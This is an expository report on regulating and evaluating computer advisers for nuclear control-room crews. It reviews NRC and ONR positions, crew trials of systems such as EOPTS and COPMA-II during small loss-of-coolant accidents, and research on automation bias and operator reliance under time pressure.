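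One of the paper's examples is an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. No standard covers this use specifically. The regulators would expect a plant to choose the closest existing standards, identify where the AI falls outside them, and add safeguards for the remaining risk. The paper's list of relevant standards includes those on safety categories and digital safety systems but neither of the two on computerized procedures, so a plant would have to add those two itself. The regulators also want the simplest technology that will do the job, which favors a few readable rules over a neural network, though it is less clear that it favors a system with 601 rules.

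They argue that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety, and that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. This seems to conflict with the zero-failure formula, which applies to any program that stays the same, including a neural network whose training has ended. The conflict is mostly about the formula's assumptions, because nobody can show that the test accidents match future ones, and a model that keeps learning is no longer the program that passed the tests.

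The paper mainly proposes relying on the surrounding system. For example, a conventional program could restrict a neural network to choosing among approved procedures, and could block any advice to stop the last injection pump. This limits the harm from a strange output, but the network could still choose the wrong procedure for the accident. The paper is not formal guidance, and acceptance by one of the three regulators does not bind the others.

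The American position has changed little since then. In October 2024 the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. A page that the NRC updated in November 2026 still describes the framework as generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that may need clarification. (Readers looking for these documents should know that the agency now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026. NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that the two terms cover the same technologies.)

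*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports on a review that found possible gaps in 71 guides. The gaps concern, among other things, actions that the guides assume a person will carry out, software for critical applications, and training and human factors, all of which matter for a system that advises operators. The contractor behind the review recommended new guidance on testing for rare events, which would include a small leak with a false reading. The NRC's working group preferred to write new guidance, and new regulations were among its least favored options. Until such guidance exists, Dennis noted, applicants and reviewers will find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

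*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which two national laboratories and the NRC prepared and evaluated a mock application for machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment. The report on the exercise was still a draft in March 2026, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. In May 2026 the NRC (2026) presented a way to decide how closely to examine condition monitoring, based on the safety significance of the equipment, what the monitoring does, what happens if it fails, and whether the technology is proven or new. An emergency adviser that uses a new kind of learned model would need close examination on all four criteria.

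Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has also started with easier uses. *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026) describes a project in which regulators and companies discussed two proposed systems that use machine learning to interpret images. They found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with British regulation, which sets goals and leaves companies to show how they meet them. This is not ONR's formal position, and ONR notes that few plants worldwide use AI in operation, particularly for functions related to safety. It suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate while a plant gains experience with a new system. For example, engineers could compare an expert system's advice with the crew's actions for a period before showing the advice to the crew.

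The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes international workshops at which regulators, plant operators and technologists examined a mock safety case for AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. This is the closest exercise to a review of an emergency adviser, although detecting an anomaly is only the first step of an adviser's job. The participants concluded that the technical justification is still a challenge, and that being able to explain an output is not enough for uses with serious safety consequences.

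These documents neither ban AI advice in an emergency nor set out what would be enough for approval. A rule-based adviser is easier to approve because existing software standards apply to it and a reviewer can trace each recommendation to a procedure. A learned model must meet the same standards as far as they apply, and its developer must also show that the training data cover the plant's accidents and that the model stays within its limits.

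A plant could reduce that burden by using the learned model only to rank suspected faults and leaving the advice on injection and coolant pumps to the rules, although a wrong ranking may still mislead the crew. The plant would also have to control updates, because each retraining produces a new program, and testers would have to rerun the scenario matrix and restart the count of random tests from zero.

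## Measuring whether crews do better with the system

An expert system can pass every validation scenario and still not help the crew, who might do just as well with paper procedures or be slowed down by the extra screen. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare crews who have the system with crews who don't, using the same simulated accidents. They have done this for several systems since 1983. Some aids made crews more accurate, one made no measurable difference, and an extra safety display made operators perform worse.

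### Designing a fair comparison

The participants should be licensed operators working as a crew, because an aid changes who reads the procedure, who checks the panels and how much they talk to each other. Licensed operators are hard to recruit. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* reviews three experiments from a joint programme of the NRC and the University of Central Florida that used students as stand-ins. One experiment had 71 students, and the others had 18 and 30 experienced operators. The students worked on simplified tasks and displays. Students are suitable for testing how easily people find a gauge on a screen, but not whether an aid helps someone who already knows what a small leak looks like.

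Crews working without the system should have the plant's current procedures and a full set of instruments, so that the comparison is realistic. Both groups should also get the same instructions. If only one group is told to follow the procedure to the letter, the experiment partly measures the effect of that instruction.

Crews improve as the day goes on, and some accidents are harder than others. If every crew used paper in the morning and the computer in the afternoon, the effect of practice would look like a benefit of the computer. Counterbalancing spreads such effects evenly. Take two small LOCAs of similar difficulty, accident A with a hole in a cold leg and accident B with a hole in a hot leg:

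| Crew | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with the system | B on paper |
| 2 | A on paper | B with the system |
| 3 | B with the system | A on paper |
| 4 | B on paper | A with the system |

Each accident appears equally often in each format, and each format comes first equally often. The experiment can use any multiple of four crews.

LeBlanc, Powers and colleagues (2015), in *A Pilot Study Investigating the Effects of Advanced Nuclear Power Plant Control*, planned a larger study at Idaho National Laboratory to test overview displays, which collect the most important readings on one screen. They prepared a simple and a complex version of each accident. A crew that had the displays for one version of the LOCA would also have them for the other, and would work without them when a steam generator was faulty. Measuring how the displays affect performance during a LOCA would therefore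 require comparing different crews. They tried the methods on only one crew, which was enough to test the scenarios and the scoring but not the displays.

Licensed operators have used paper procedures for years, so if they are tested after only an hour with a new system, the results will reflect their inexperience with it as much as its quality. Crews should first practise with the system until they stop getting faster, on simulated accidents that are not in the test.

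The easiest way to count errors is to write down the ideal sequence of steps and count every departure from it. Two observers will usually agree on the total, but some departures are good practice. In simulator tests at two American plants, with up to 11 crews from each, crews sometimes had to assess the situation and plan for themselves because the procedures did not fully cover the accident. This method would have counted their departures from the ideal sequence as errors.

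LeBlanc and colleagues instead scored crews on the goals they achieved. Experts broke each accident into goals and the actions needed to reach them, and weighted these by importance on a five-point scale. An observer recorded whether and when the crew achieved each one, and an expert could review unclear cases on video. For a small LOCA, one goal could be to stop the coolant pumps within two minutes of meeting the criterion for stopping them. A crew that did so would get full marks for that goal, even if it had read two pages ahead in the procedure.

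A crew can carry out every step promptly without understanding where the accident is heading, so speed and errors are not enough to judge whether crews do better. The Idaho study also stopped the simulator at chosen moments to ask the operators about the state of the plant, and had them rate their workload. The simulator can supply the most important results, which for a small LOCA include the lowest subcooling margin, the amount of water lost and how long any fuel was uncovered.

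The number of crews determines how small an effect the experiment can detect. For two separate groups, a common rule of thumb is

crews per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the true difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much crews vary. That many crews give an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose crews' times to stop the pumps have a standard deviation of 40 seconds and the system saves 20 seconds. Then d is 0.5, and the experiment needs 64 crews in each group, far more than any plant has.

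Testing each crew both with and without the system reduces the number of crews needed, because fast crews tend to be fast both times. If the correlation between a crew's two times is 0.75, the standard deviation of the difference between them is 28 seconds, and about 16 crews in all would be enough. Few of the experiments below had that many.

### Response trees and an extra safety display

In a 1983 experiment, 28 reactor operators had to line up piping to inject coolant into a simulated reactor and stop its temperature from rising. The experiment measured their performance with and without Idaho's response-tree aid, which looks for a working path when components have failed. *Response tree evaluation* reports that the aid did not improve performance.

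If half of the operators had the aid, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit smaller than about one standard deviation. The task also tested only one skill, lining up pipes and valves, which trained operators may do well without help. It did not test whether they could choose among several safety functions during an accident.

*Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators* (1984) describes the set-up, in which operators responded to simulated accidents using colour displays and a transparent touch panel. The Idaho group then improved the aid and tested the new version, called the automated response tree system, in a second controlled experiment with trained operators. A 1985 report covers that experiment and has the same main title as the first report, *Response tree evaluation*. The 1983 result is therefore evidence against the first version of the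 aid, not against response trees in general.

Another Idaho experiment had a less encouraging result when it tested safety parameter displays, which American plants installed after Three Mile Island. In *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays*, Blackman and Gilmore (1984) had operators from an experimental reactor control a simulated plant through six faults, including a broken steam generator tube and a loss of the coolant pumps. All of them used a touch-screen control panel. Some also had one of four safety displays, which showed the readings as bars, a star, meters or a plot of pressure against temperature.

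The operators did better with the control panel alone. Blackman and Gilmore measured how far important readings strayed from their proper values, how long they stayed out of tolerance and how accurately the operators chose their actions, so the finding does not depend only on speed. They suggest that the operators may have lost time dividing their attention between two screens, or may have had too little experience with the safety displays.

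However, the experiment's control panel was unusually good because it put all the necessary controls and readings close together on one screen, unlike the large panels in control rooms of the time. This made it a kind of safety display itself, so a second screen added little. A second screen could have been more useful in a real control room, where the same readings might be several metres apart. The experiment is still a good reason to test an adviser beside the crew's existing displays, because the crew will have to divide its attention between them.

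### EOPTS on a training simulator

EOPTS, the procedure tracker for boiling water reactors, did much better. *Testing an expert system* (Spurgin, Orvis and colleagues, 1988) compares crews' responses to simulated accidents with and without it. The main trial used professional operators on Kuosheng's training simulator. In the first phase, three crews used EOPTS and three used paper flowcharts in four accidents. In the second phase, six crews used each format.

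The crews with EOPTS had faster median times for 16 of the 18 responses analysed and took about 75% less time overall. Crews with flowcharts made about twice as many errors and failed to correct 65% of them, compared with 27% for crews with EOPTS. The flowchart crews therefore left nearly five times as many errors uncorrected.

The trial also produced results for the plant itself in one accident, a LOCA. The water level was below the top of the fuel for an average of 92.5 seconds with EOPTS and 325 seconds with flowcharts. Hydrogen in the drywell, the inner part of the containment, peaked at 5.9% with EOPTS and 8.8% with flowcharts. These are the most valuable figures from the trial because they do not depend on how an error is defined. Similar figures for the other accidents would have made the case much stronger.

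The error counts are less convincing. The researchers counted an error whenever a crew departed from the actions that EOPTS specified. The EOPTS crews could see those actions on their screen, and the researchers had told them to follow the system's instructions exactly. The flowchart crews received no equivalent instruction and were scored against EOPTS running out of their sight.

The crews also had little experience with either format, and the flowchart crews improved considerably between the two phases. One of the flowchart crews studied the procedures beforehand and set up the plant computer to display the readings they called for. It responded about as fast as the crews with EOPTS. Some of EOPTS's advantage may therefore have come from having the right readings in one place, which a much simpler program could provide.

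The aid created some problems with teamwork. Supervisors tended to follow the accident mainly through EOPTS, and operators at the panels worried that they did not know where the crew was in the procedures. The most common source of error with flowcharts was misreading a step, while with EOPTS it was communication with the operators at the panels. One supervisor ordered the same emergency depressurization twice because the screen was slow to show that it had started.

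### Two aids for diagnosis

The 1991 trial of DISKET at Halden tested diagnosis, not the use of procedures. Endestad, Holmstroem and Volden (1992) report in *Effects on operators' problem solving behaviour* that operators made better diagnoses with the system. Operators with DISKET went directly to a narrow set of possibilities, while those without it searched more broadly and with less focus.

A narrow search is efficient when the program has suggested the right fault, and the better diagnoses indicate that it usually had. But operators can miss a fault that the program didn't suggest. If a steam generator tube breaks while water is also leaking into the containment, a crew that quickly confirms the broken tube may have no reason to check the sump.

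*Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance* reports a drawback of this kind from an experiment outside nuclear control rooms, which compared ways for an expert system to direct its users' attention. Focusing users on the most critical cases worked as intended, but they did worse on less critical but still important cases than when they could choose where to look. A trial of a small-LOCA adviser should therefore include a second, less obvious fault and record which instruments the crew checks.

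Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, worried that an operator who only has to follow a program's advice may stop thinking, while one who has to understand and check the program as well as the plant may have too much to do. They built a system that detected faults in a simulated nuclear plant and worked out their causes and consequences. One group of operators used it, and a control group worked in a model of a normally equipped control room.

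The operators with the system did better at diagnosing malfunctions caused by several failures at once and those they had not practised in training. This is encouraging, since crews most need help with accidents they have never rehearsed. It is also roughly as expected, because the control group could recognize a familiar single fault from memory and had less to gain from the system. The result depends on the program covering the faults that the operators did not know.

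### COPMA-II and the small LOCA

The most relevant experiment for a small LOCA tested COPMA-II, a computerized procedure system from the Halden project. COPMA-II displays procedures, keeps the user's place in several at once and can monitor chosen readings. Converse (1995), in *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*, compared it with paper procedures at North Carolina State University.

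The university had a one-ninth-scale working model of Prairie Island, a Westinghouse PWR plant in Minnesota. Electric heaters replaced the nuclear fuel, and the coolant was Freon, which boils more easily than water. The operators controlled a real fluid in real pipes, but their control room was about a third of the normal size and had fewer alarms.

Sixteen licensed operators from a commercial plant, with between 7 and 18 years' experience, worked in eight pairs. In each pair, a senior operator read the procedure and a reactor operator worked the controls. They trained in four one-hour sessions, two on the model plant with paper procedures and two on COPMA-II. As a test of normal operation, the pairs then changed the reactor's power with both paper procedures and COPMA-II. Each pair then handled one small LOCA and one broken steam generator tube, using paper for one accident and COPMA-II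 for the other. Converse balanced the order of the accidents and the formats.

The format made no significant difference to speed or errors when the pairs changed power. In the accidents, it did:

| Measure | Small LOCA | Broken steam generator tube |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | About four times as many on paper | No significant difference |
| Time to first response | Faster on paper | Faster on paper |
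| Time from first response to completion | Faster on paper | Faster with COPMA-II |
| Workload ratings | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Over both accidents, the pairs made about half as many errors with COPMA-II as on paper. The average time to the first response was 209 seconds on paper and 297 seconds with COPMA-II.

Converse calls the reduction in errors the most important finding, but that reduction depends heavily on what counted as an error. She wrote down the shortest correct sequence of actions for each procedure and counted every departure from it. Two observers rarely disagreed about a count, and never by more than one error. But even leaving the sequence temporarily to look ahead counted as an error, and several operators said that COPMA-II, in the simple form they had learned, did not let them look ahead.

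Looking ahead may be useful, because an operator who knows that the next page asks for the steam generator levels can find the gauges in advance. Converse accepts that looking ahead may be part of skilled work, and that COPMA-II's advantage might disappear once operators learned to move around in it as easily as in paper procedures. The difference in the LOCA could therefore reflect fewer dangerous mistakes, less looking ahead, or both. Scoring the videos again by goals, as LeBlanc and colleagues would, could distinguish between these explanations.

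Another weakness is that only four pairs used each format in the LOCA. There are 70 ways to divide eight pairs into two groups of four, and in two of them one group takes all four of the best places. If the format made no difference, a perfect separation would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the groups overlapped at all, the probability of a result at least that extreme would be nearly 6% or more, so a test based only on ranks could reach the usual 5% level only with a perfect separation. Converse used a test that accounts for the size of the differences, which can detect more but relies on assumptions that are hard to check with so few pairs.

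She also reports that three of the eight pairs made significantly fewer errors with COPMA-II in the accidents, while the others showed no difference. These results for individual pairs deserve little weight. Each pair used a different format for each accident, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the accident. The test also appears to need at least 22 independent results, and eight pairs handling two accidents produce only 16. Converse recommends at least 20 to 30 operators for future studies, but even 30 operators working in pairs would provide only 15 results for each format.

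Operators' opinions are a poor substitute for these measurements. When the pairs changed reactor power, they rated their own performance at 70 out of 100 with COPMA-II and 51 with paper procedures, although they made no fewer errors with it. Several wanted the system in their own control room. Such opinions affect whether a crew will use an adviser, but they are weak evidence of whether it will help.

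### How much speed is accuracy worth?

Converse describes the results as a trade of speed for accuracy and argues that errors usually matter more in an accident than how quickly the crew starts the procedure. In a small LOCA, whether errors matter more than speed depends on the decision the crew is making.

In the worked accident, the circuit was losing 15 kg/s after ten minutes and could lose another 60 tonnes before the fuel started to uncover. The extra 89 seconds that the pairs took with COPMA-II would cost

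15 × 89 = 1,335 kg

or about 2% of the reserve. A crew should gladly accept that delay to avoid choosing the wrong cooldown rate. But the same delay in stopping the coolant pumps would use up about three-quarters of the two minutes available.

The experiment did not measure how long operators took to stop the pumps. In the LOCA, the first response was the operator's first attempt to trip the reactor, which protection systems do automatically in a commercial plant. The response counted as complete when the operator switched off the pressurizer heaters, which does not show whether the plant was stable. The delay is therefore a reason for caution about the software, but it cannot be applied directly to a particular decision in a real plant.

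Some of the delay probably came from fixable design details. Operators said they had to enlarge the window showing the current step, wait for procedures to appear and click several times on boxes that were too small. Converse doubts the last two explanations because waiting and repeated clicking should have slowed the rest of the response too, and overall completion times did not differ. But completion was slower with COPMA-II in the LOCA, so these problems may have mattered there. In the tube break, time saved elsewhere could have hidden their effect.

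Evidence from other fields suggests that greater accuracy need not slow people down. Technicians maintaining tanks made about a third as many errors with an electronic manual as with a paper one but took slightly longer, partly because the computer was slow. Experts using electronic checklists in missile launch centres were 10% faster and made 58% fewer errors. EOPTS also improved both speed and accuracy. A fast computer with a well-designed screen can probably avoid much of the delay in the COPMA-II trial, but a trial with experienced crews would have to confirm this.

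### Other trials of computerized procedures

Several smaller trials of the 1990s compared computerized procedures with paper:

| System | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COPMA, the first version (1990) | 14 operators at Halden, simulated disturbances | Slower to open the right procedure; slightly more errors, but not significantly |
| Emergency Operator Support System, Japan (1993) | Ten crews | About half as many errors |
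| COPRO (1995) | One operator, small LOCA | Faster than on paper |
| A Korean system (1997) | Broken steam generator tube on a full-scope simulator | Paper took 37% longer |

The trial of the first COPMA shows how fragile such results can be. The two groups had already performed differently in a test before the experiment. After the researchers adjusted for this, the group with COPMA came out slightly ahead. Under random assignment, such differences arise by chance, so it isn't clear that the researchers should have adjusted for them. According to Converse, the original researchers thought some teams had been slow because they were unusually cautious or double-checked readings that the computer was already monitoring. That checking could be worth the time in an emergency.

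In the COPRO trial, a single operator faced a small loss-of-coolant accident, but one person's results cannot show how a crew would perform. The operator believed that crews would make fewer errors with the system, but the trial did not test this.

Observers who watched crews train in a newly computerized control room in the late 1990s found that supervisors could work through the emergency procedures almost alone because the computer gave them the readings. The operators at the panels spoke to them less and had more time to watch the plant. The crew might then be better at catching a wrong diagnosis because more people are looking at independent evidence, or worse at it if they no longer tell each other what they see. A trial that measures only the supervisor's speed would miss both effects.

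*Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures* compared operators' usual way of diagnosing a fault with a process that included an expert system. The system quickly suggested the procedures most likely to apply, which made diagnosis easier and reduced errors. Abnormal procedures cover faults that have not yet become emergencies, so the result is most relevant to a very small leak before the reactor trips.

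Researchers have had few opportunities to run better experiments. LeBlanc and colleagues noted in 2015 that none of the 99 reactors then operating in the United States had fully modernized its control room. The industry had been replacing old equipment one system at a time and was not widely adopting advanced aids such as computerized procedures. Researchers would therefore have struggled to find licensed American crews with years of practice using such aids.

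### Why the results differ

Task difficulty explains part of the pattern. COPMA-II made no difference when experienced operators changed the reactor's power, which they do routinely. Sassen and colleagues' support system helped with multiple failures and with faults the operators had not practised. An aid can do little to improve what crews already do well, so a trial that uses only familiar accidents may understate its value. But difficulty does not explain why COPMA-II reduced errors in the small LOCA and not in the tube break. The procedures for the two accidents were similar, and none of the operators said one was harder than the other.

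The result depends as much on what the system is compared with. The extra safety display did worse than a control panel that already had everything on one screen. EOPTS did much better than large flowcharts that the crews barely knew, except with the crew that had prepared for the flowcharts. A plant should therefore be wary of assuming that a published improvement would apply to its own control room. If its crews know their procedures well and already have a good display of the subcooling margin, an adviser could help them much less.

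The results also depend on what each aid did. DISKET suggested what was wrong, while EOPTS and COPMA-II helped crews follow procedures that experts had already written. Most of the evidence for fewer errors comes from aids that help crews follow procedures, and the errors were often departures from those procedures. Preventing such errors is useful when the procedure suits the accident, but it is little evidence for a system that generates its own recovery plan, as the response tree was designed to do.

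These experiments justify moderate confidence that software tracking the procedures would help the imaginary PWR's crew avoid missing steps, and somewhat less confidence that a list of suspected faults would improve the crew's diagnosis. They do not show that the crew would stop the coolant pumps sooner or keep more water over the core. The best evidence on keeping water over the core comes from the single LOCA in the EOPTS trial, which involved a different type of reactor and crews who were new to both formats.

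## How reliance on recommendations goes wrong under time pressure

The trials of EOPTS, DISKET and COPMA-II measured how an aid affected operators when it worked. Crews also have to cope when the aid is wrong or gives no warning, and most of the evidence on that comes from pilots and students. Researchers call the central problem automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's recommendation, or on its lack of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. People make a commission error when they act wrongly on the aid's advice, and an omission error when they fail to act because the aid gave no warning.

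### Following wrong advice

Suppose a steam generator tube breaks at the imaginary PWR while the containment pressure gauge falsely reads high. The program raises the margin limit from 17°F to 59°F, the value for adverse conditions. When the margin drops to 40°F, R8 recommends stopping all the coolant pumps, although the crew should leave them running after a tube break. The panels show normal radiation and a normal sump level in the containment, so the crew could catch the mistake with a quick check. If the crew stops the pumps without checking, it loses the normal pressurizer spray when it most needs to control the pressure.

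Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without an automated monitor. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. The eighty students steered with a joystick, watched four gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half had the monitor, which announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the monitor made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

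The monitor gave six wrong instructions, and the gauges or map contradicted each one. On average, the students followed 3.92 of them (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The participants were students earning course credit, with little training and nothing at stake. Licensed operators know far more about what their instruments mean, so the 65% is not an estimate for a control room. But professional pilots make such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more often and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

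Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the monitor made no measurable difference. Neither did adding a second crew member, though that person was also doing a set of multiplication problems. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly either. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did help. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, a reduction of about a third. They still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, even though they had been warned about this mistake minutes earlier.

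### Missing what the aid misses

The monitor also failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without a monitor missed 0.18. Both groups could see the events on the same gauges and map, so the difference arose because the students with the monitor had stopped looking as carefully. Errors of both kinds were more common among those who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the task.

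*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why such lapses are hard to prevent. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for years will not watch it closely.

In *Lessons Learned from Pilot Errors Using Automated Systems in Advanced Technology Aircraft*, Nelson, Byers and colleagues found the same habit outside the laboratory. They reviewed 200 reports of aircraft that had strayed from their assigned altitude and analysed those in which automation played a part. Nelson, who had described REACTOR in 1982, used response trees to analyse the pilots' work. The researchers concluded that pilots had left both the flying and the monitoring to the automation, and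 assumed that the autopilot would level off at the right altitude. The reports show how these errors happen, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because pilots and controllers chose which incidents to report.

The equivalent in a small LOCA would be a leak during a shutdown, which the rules for the imaginary PWR do not cover. A crew used to seeing advice on the screen could take its absence as a sign that nothing was wrong while the pressurizer level drifted. Bainbridge recommends that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and a message that the rules do not apply would meet this recommendation. Designers can easily write such a message for a dead sensor or a known gap in the rules, but they cannot write one for an accident that nobody thought of, because the program cannot detect that it is missing a rule.

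The training that reduced commission errors had no effect on omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report that pairs missed unannounced events as often as people working alone. Giving one operator a short list of instruments to watch independently of the screen would probably be better, although none of these experiments tested that.

Operators would still omit steps without the aid. For *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) ran ten exercises with 24 groups of operators on a boiling water reactor simulator. The groups had no expert system, and their omission error rate was above 5%. An aid that prompts operators reliably could prevent many such errors while causing a few new ones.

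### Settling on the first diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis can do more damage than a wrong action because it leads to several wrong actions. In *Cognitive Environment Simulation*, Woods, Roth and Pople treat it as a common-mode failure, a single cause that defeats several independent protections. A plant may have two injection pumps in case one fails, but a crew that wrongly believes the circuit is too full will turn both down. Woods and colleagues built a computer simulation of how operators decide what to do, partly so that designers could test a new aid before installing it.

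The best experiment on how a suggestion affects an expert's thinking comes from aviation. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather with one of three versions of a computer aid. In the simplest version, the pilot sketched a route and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. The next version could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third did all of this and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

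On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the third version of the program proposed a poor route between two severe storms that might merge, because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose this one, compared with three of ten using the second version and four of ten using the third, which proposed it unasked. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as one against four about 30% of the time, so the trend is only suggestive.

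Nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion also worked out another kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several rejected the better western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, then went back to the computer's route without examining its weak point. One of them admitted afterwards that he preferred the western route. These pilots had looked for alternatives but judged the western route more severely than the computer's, so Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a description.

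Suppose the program suggests a hole in a cold leg, and the supervisor considers an open relief valve but dismisses it because the panel shows the valve closed. The crew returns to the cold-leg diagnosis without asking why the pressurizer is filling, which a cold-leg hole would not normally cause. DISKET's users could be open to this mistake because they went directly to a narrow set of faults. False memories may then make the mistake harder to correct. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so a supervisor may sincerely recall seeing water in the sump when there was none.

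Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should offer the best route of each kind, for instance one north of a storm and one south, so the pilot has to compare them. For a leak, the screen could show two or three possible faults and the reading that would best distinguish them. Layton and colleagues acknowledge that users may fix on the options displayed and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor. The safety-function checks in the crew's ordinary procedures are a useful second defence.

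### One sensor behind two displays

When one faulty gauge feeds both the expert system and the panel, the system's advice will be consistent with the panel's wrong reading. A crew that checks the advice against the panel, as it was trained to do, will then trust the advice more.

A little arithmetic shows how much protection is lost. Suppose a gauge misleads in 2% of accidents. Two gauges that fail independently would both mislead in

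0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 0.04% of accidents. One gauge that feeds two displays misleads on both in 2% of accidents, which is 50 times as often. Real gauges fall somewhere in between, since they can share a cause of error.

Bainbridge reports a suggestion to use directly wired displays for the most important readings and computer displays for the detail. This protects a crew from a computer fault, but not from a bad sensor connected to both displays. A better check uses a different physical quantity, as R5 does with the relief tank. Each recommendation could include one such reading that was not used to produce it. But the extra reading may respond more slowly or need more interpretation, and the plant may not have one for some decisions.

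There is little experimental evidence on how reliance on recommendations goes wrong under time pressure. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their gauges were always right, so anyone who checked them could find the correct answer. A crew with a misleading gauge has a harder task, so experiments with perfect gauges probably understate the danger of relying on a wrong recommendation.

### Skill and awareness of the plant

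Bainbridge mainly argues that automation takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves the operator with the hard parts, while removing the practice needed to do them. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators who supervise a computer have fewer chances to do either. The first generation can rely on skills they learned before the automation, but their successors never acquire those skills.

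A separate problem is that an operator controlling a plant needs time to build a picture of its recent past and likely future. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel for the process. If the adviser fails eight minutes into a small LOCA, a supervisor who has followed the accident through its screen does not have that time. They may know the last recommendation but not whether the pressure was falling before it appeared.

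This argument was about automatic control in process industries, so it needs some adjustment for an emergency adviser. Operators seldom handle emergencies, so they have little daily practice to lose. They could lose their simulator practice, though, if every session includes a working adviser that calculates the subcooling margin for them.

The experiments Bainbridge reviews had mixed results. Johannsen and Rouse found in 1981 that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, pilots planned more deeply with the autopilot on, perhaps because it freed them to think. An adviser that does the steam-table arithmetic could likewise give a supervisor more time to think about the leak. Practicing without the adviser is the obvious way for crews to keep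 their skills, but it takes simulator time they also need for learning to work with the adviser.

### The work of checking

An operator who distrusts the aid and checks everything takes on extra work. According to Bainbridge, a study that Ephrath reported in 1980 found worse performance with computer aiding, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Skitka's students did not find the task any easier with the monitor than without it, and their steering was no better. Nelson and colleagues report that cockpit automation mainly reduced workload when workload was already low, as during a long cruise, and could increase it during a busy descent.

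A small LOCA has similar peaks. In the first ten minutes, the crew confirms the reactor trip, looks into a failed pump and finds the right procedure. To check a recommendation to stop the coolant pumps, the crew has to find the pressure, water temperature and injection flow, then work out the margin. This could take most of the two minutes available. A slow start like the one with COPMA-II would leave even less time.

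One countermeasure is to check fewer recommendations, as the Beznau plant does with its key steps. Another is to display the readings needed for each check beside the advice, ideally from a source independent of the program. Both make checking faster, but someone has to choose the checks in advance, and the error may be in a step they left out.

Bainbridge also argues that if the computer processes more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Even when the system has only a few readable rules, in practice the crew must judge whether its advice suits the plant in front of them.

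### Too many false warnings

An expert system that runs all day can give many false warnings before an accident occurs. If it gives one a month, a plant's operators will see 480 in 40 years, and most operators will never see a small LOCA. They will correctly learn that its warnings are usually false. A crew that had seen the original R9 advise reducing injection every day during normal operation would have little reason to take the program seriously during a leak.

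But losing trust does not always make people ignore bad advice. Skitka's students thought their monitor gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. The students who thought it gave more wrong instructions did make fewer commission errors, so low trust seems to offer a little protection.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence before the program issues a warning, but this would delay warnings too long for the coolant pumps. Keeping emergency advice off the screen until the reactor trips would have removed R9's daily nuisance, but it would also withhold that advice during a leak too small to cause a trip. Bainbridge thinks deliberately adding failures to keep operators alert is a bad idea because they would stop trusting the system.

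### Time pressure, workload and stress

Time pressure, workload and stress often occur together and are easy to confuse. Time pressure means having less time than the task needs. Workload is how much a person has to do at once. Stress is the person's reaction to the situation, including fear. A supervisor deciding on a cooldown rate may have a heavy workload but half an hour to decide. The same supervisor may have only one thing to do about the coolant pumps but just two minutes to do it.

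Most of the evidence concerns workload. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that operators become complacent, meaning they don't monitor automation closely enough, when other tasks compete for their attention. Skitka's students had such a task, since they had to steer continuously. But Bainbridge quotes an older finding by Sinaiko that seems to conflict with this. People let the computer make most of the decisions when their workload was light, but overrode it much more often under heavy loads. Both findings can be true because overriding a computer is different from checking it, so a busy supervisor could reject good advice on one matter and fail to notice bad advice on another.

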